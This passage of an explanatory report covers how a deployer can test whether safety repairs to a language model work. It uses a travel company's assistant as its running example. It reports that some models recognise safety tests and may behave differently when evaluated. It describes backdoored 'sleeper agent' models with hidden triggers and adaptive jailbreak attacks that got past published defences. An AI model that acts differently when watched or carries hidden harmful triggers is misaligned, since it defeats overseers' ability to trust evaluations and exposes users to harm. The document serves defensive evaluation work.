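The tests also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one prompt usually aren't. In Arena's test, failures clustered in certain requests. 凤凰网 reports that the average compliance rate was 15% for a single run and 28.8% for at least one compliance in five runs. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would have been about 56%.

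A tester who runs 60 prompts five times each therefore has 300 answers but much less information than 300 different prompts would give. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt and m the number of runs for each, N answers are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 answers are worth about 100. Repeated runs are still useful, because they reveal requests that the model refuses once and answers the next time, but more prompts are usually worth more than more repeats.

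Because of the same clustering, an attacker gains less from repeating one request. But the attacker can reword the request, and each new wording may be closer to an independent try.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of test prompts predates the repair. Some of the prompts may never have worked on this model, and the repair may have included training on similar prompts. A real attacker adapts each new message to the model's last reply. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past most of 12 published defences, many of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

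MLCommons warns that its fixed test, the *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, uses artificial prompts and does not test sustained conversations. It also lists the selection of prompts, the judge's errors and the variation in a model's replies as sources of "substantial uncertainty".

Public prompts can also end up in training data, and a model trained on them may refuse the test questions and little else. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse include attacks that take several messages. In the chemical test, 1.4% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, so an attacker would need about 50 independent attempts for an even chance of success. The travel company could also keep some of its own prompts private, particularly from any vendor that sells it a repair.

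Another way to measure robustness is to estimate how much a successful attack would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading closed models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. A price is easier to interpret than a success rate because a company can compare it with what an attacker might gain. However, it only shows what one team needed to spend, and a more skilled attacker might spend less.

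An ordinary deployer can run a smaller version of such a test. It can hire people who didn't build the repair, tell them how it works, and give them a fixed number of tries on each of about 50 harmful requests. The testers should try equally hard to break the unrepaired model. If their attacks fail on that model too, the attacks were probably weak, and the repaired model's good score is little evidence that the repair worked. The deployer should also report how the share of requests the model complies with grows with the number of tries. A model that complies with 2% of requests after one try and 60% after 50 has brittle refusals, even if its average score is good.

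### Why a Safety Index score isn't a service's score

A deployer might hope to use a public ranking in place of some of this work. The most relevant one is probably Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, whose public evaluations are adapted from FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, OR-Bench and Iris Safety. It tests each type of harm with both harmful and harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing every request on a subject.

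The firm runs open-weight models locally without classifiers to simulate what a motivated person could do after downloading the weights. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may run classifiers. The index therefore doesn't compare the refusals trained into open and closed models on equal terms. It does reflect a real difference in what users can access, because they can't remove the classifiers from a closed service.

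The travel company's assistant differs from both because it has a standing instruction, classifiers, restricted tools and perhaps fine-tuned or compressed weights. Its filters could stop many of the bare model's harmful answers, but they could also block harmless messages that the bare model would answer. Customisation could have weakened refusals that the index measured on the original weights. A good score is a reason to shortlist a model, but it doesn't replace testing the service.

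The index also leaves out much of what worries this company. The examples in its list of risks include offensive hacking, self-harm and child safety, but not fraud. Because the index combines the rates of refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones into one number, a change in either can go unnoticed. For example, if refusals made up a hypothetical two thirds of the score, a repair that raised refusal of harmful requests from 95% to 99% but lowered acceptance of harmless ones from 90% to 82% would leave the score unchanged.

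The company should test both the bare model and the complete service, because a good filter can hide a failed repair when only the complete service is tested. Testing the complete service shows what guests can get from it. Testing the bare model shows whether the repair did anything and what protection would remain if a programmer accidentally disconnected the filters.

### Hidden triggers

Even a large and varied test can miss a behaviour that appears only after a particular input. Someone can train a model to behave normally until it sees a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then do something harmful. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

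Random testing has almost no chance of finding an unusual trigger. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences. The rule of three doesn't help either, because the trigger would hardly ever appear among ordinary prompts. This is most worrying for deployers whose model has passed through several parties, since they may not know who trained it or on what data.

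Researchers have two main approaches to detection. They can search for inputs that make the model behave oddly, which works best if they can guess what the trigger or the harmful behaviour looks like, or they can look inside the model. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on the activations of models like Hubinger's and could tell almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and it is unclear how well such probes would work on a model that someone else had tampered with.

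Failing to find a trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model has none. The repairs in this field don't resolve this uncertainty. SDA, for example, treats the general loss of safety in fine-tuned models and makes no assumption about triggers. Han and Takahashi cite two other methods, Mudjacking and Patcher, that repair triggered failures after deployment. A company that can't tolerate this risk should choose a model whose history it can trace.

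### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test. In June 2026, the research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from near zero to almost the level of American models within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

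A safety test could be biased in either direction if the model responds differently to prompts that look artificial. The model may refuse more often when a prompt looks like a safety test than it would with a real user. But it may also comply more often when a scenario looks fictional, because complying appears harmless, and the test would then make it look less safe than it is. The company therefore can't assume that a test score is a cautious estimate of the model's safety.

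The easiest check is to read the chain of thought. The company can count how often the model mentions being tested and compare its refusals with and without such remarks. This comparison isn't conclusive, because artificial-looking prompts may differ from realistic ones in other ways. A better method is to write each request in two versions, one like a benchmark question and one like a guest's message, and compare the results. The second version is best based on real conversations with personal details removed.

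Neither check is complete, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and many models don't produce a chain of thought. After launch, the company can have people review a random sample of real conversations, where there is no test to recognise. If harmful answers are much more common there than the company expected from the tests, the tests were misleading.

### Checking which model is running

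A test result applies only to the model that the company tested. Engineers may later load an older file, a different compressed version or the wrong hotel's extra weights. To catch this, the company can record a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. The server can recompute the hash at startup and shut down if it doesn't match the recorded one.

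A hash covers only the files, so it won't reveal changes to the standing instruction, the temperature or the connection to the classifier. Rerunning a fixed list of prompts with known results can catch some of these changes. If the company runs the model on its own server, it can also record the model's next-token probabilities on these prompts and compare them later. Small differences are normal, because hardware and software round numbers differently, but large ones mean something has changed.

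A company that uses a model on someone else's server can't inspect the model's files. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the answers from 31 commercial Llama services with those from the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 services had a different distribution of answers. Their statistical test needs only samples of text, but it doesn't show whether compression, a changed setting or another model caused the difference. It also doesn't show whether the difference matters for safety, so the company would have to repeat its safety tests on the service.

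### How little developers disclose

Deployers usually have to run the pre-repair safety tests themselves too. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them. Results for nine of those 31 were available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

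The nine companies include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, whose models appear throughout the research on repairs. They may have run tests and kept the results private, so the count measures disclosure rather than safety. It also dates from a time of little agreement on what to publish. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) observed that safety evaluations were largely unstandardised, and that no mechanism ensured that developers of major models ran the existing ones.

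Poor disclosure is a problem at some American companies as well as Chinese ones. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) placed xAI and Meta with the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because of limited disclosure.

If a developer publishes results, the travel company should check whether they come from the weights it downloaded or from a hosted service with filters, and whether the tests included jailbreaks. It would still have to rerun the tests on the original weights to get a baseline, because scores from laboratories that use different judges and settings aren't comparable.

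### Evidence for a claim of repair

"We repaired the model" can mean several things, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The repair reduced harmful answers to direct requests | Both versions answer the same unused prompts, people check the judge, and the confidence interval excludes zero |
| Fewer than 1% of direct fraud requests get a harmful answer | At least 300 different fraud requests with no harmful answers |
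| The assistant is still useful | Scores on realistic harmless requests and ordinary tasks stay within limits that the company set beforehand |
| A persistent guest is unlikely to succeed | Testers who know the repair attack the complete service with a stated number of tries, and the same attacks work on the unrepaired model |
| The model has no hidden trigger | No practical set of prompts can show this |

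The company should write down the error rates it will accept before it sees any results, such as harmful answers to at most 1% of direct fraud requests and refusals of at most 3% of harmless ones. If it sets these limits afterwards, it will be tempted to choose ones that the model already meets. Someone who didn't build the repair should run the final test, and the company should keep the model's answers so that others can regrade them with a different judge.

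A good claim specifies the model file, the filters, the subjects, the languages and the number of attempts. For example, the company could say that its assistant gave no harmful answers to 300 new fraud requests in English, and that five testers, each allowed 200 tries, got it to write a scam message for two of 50 requests. A hotel deciding whether to use the assistant could act on that claim, though it is less impressive than "safe". The claim no longer applies once the company changes the model, the standing instruction or the filters, and it may need revising when someone publishes a new kind of attack.
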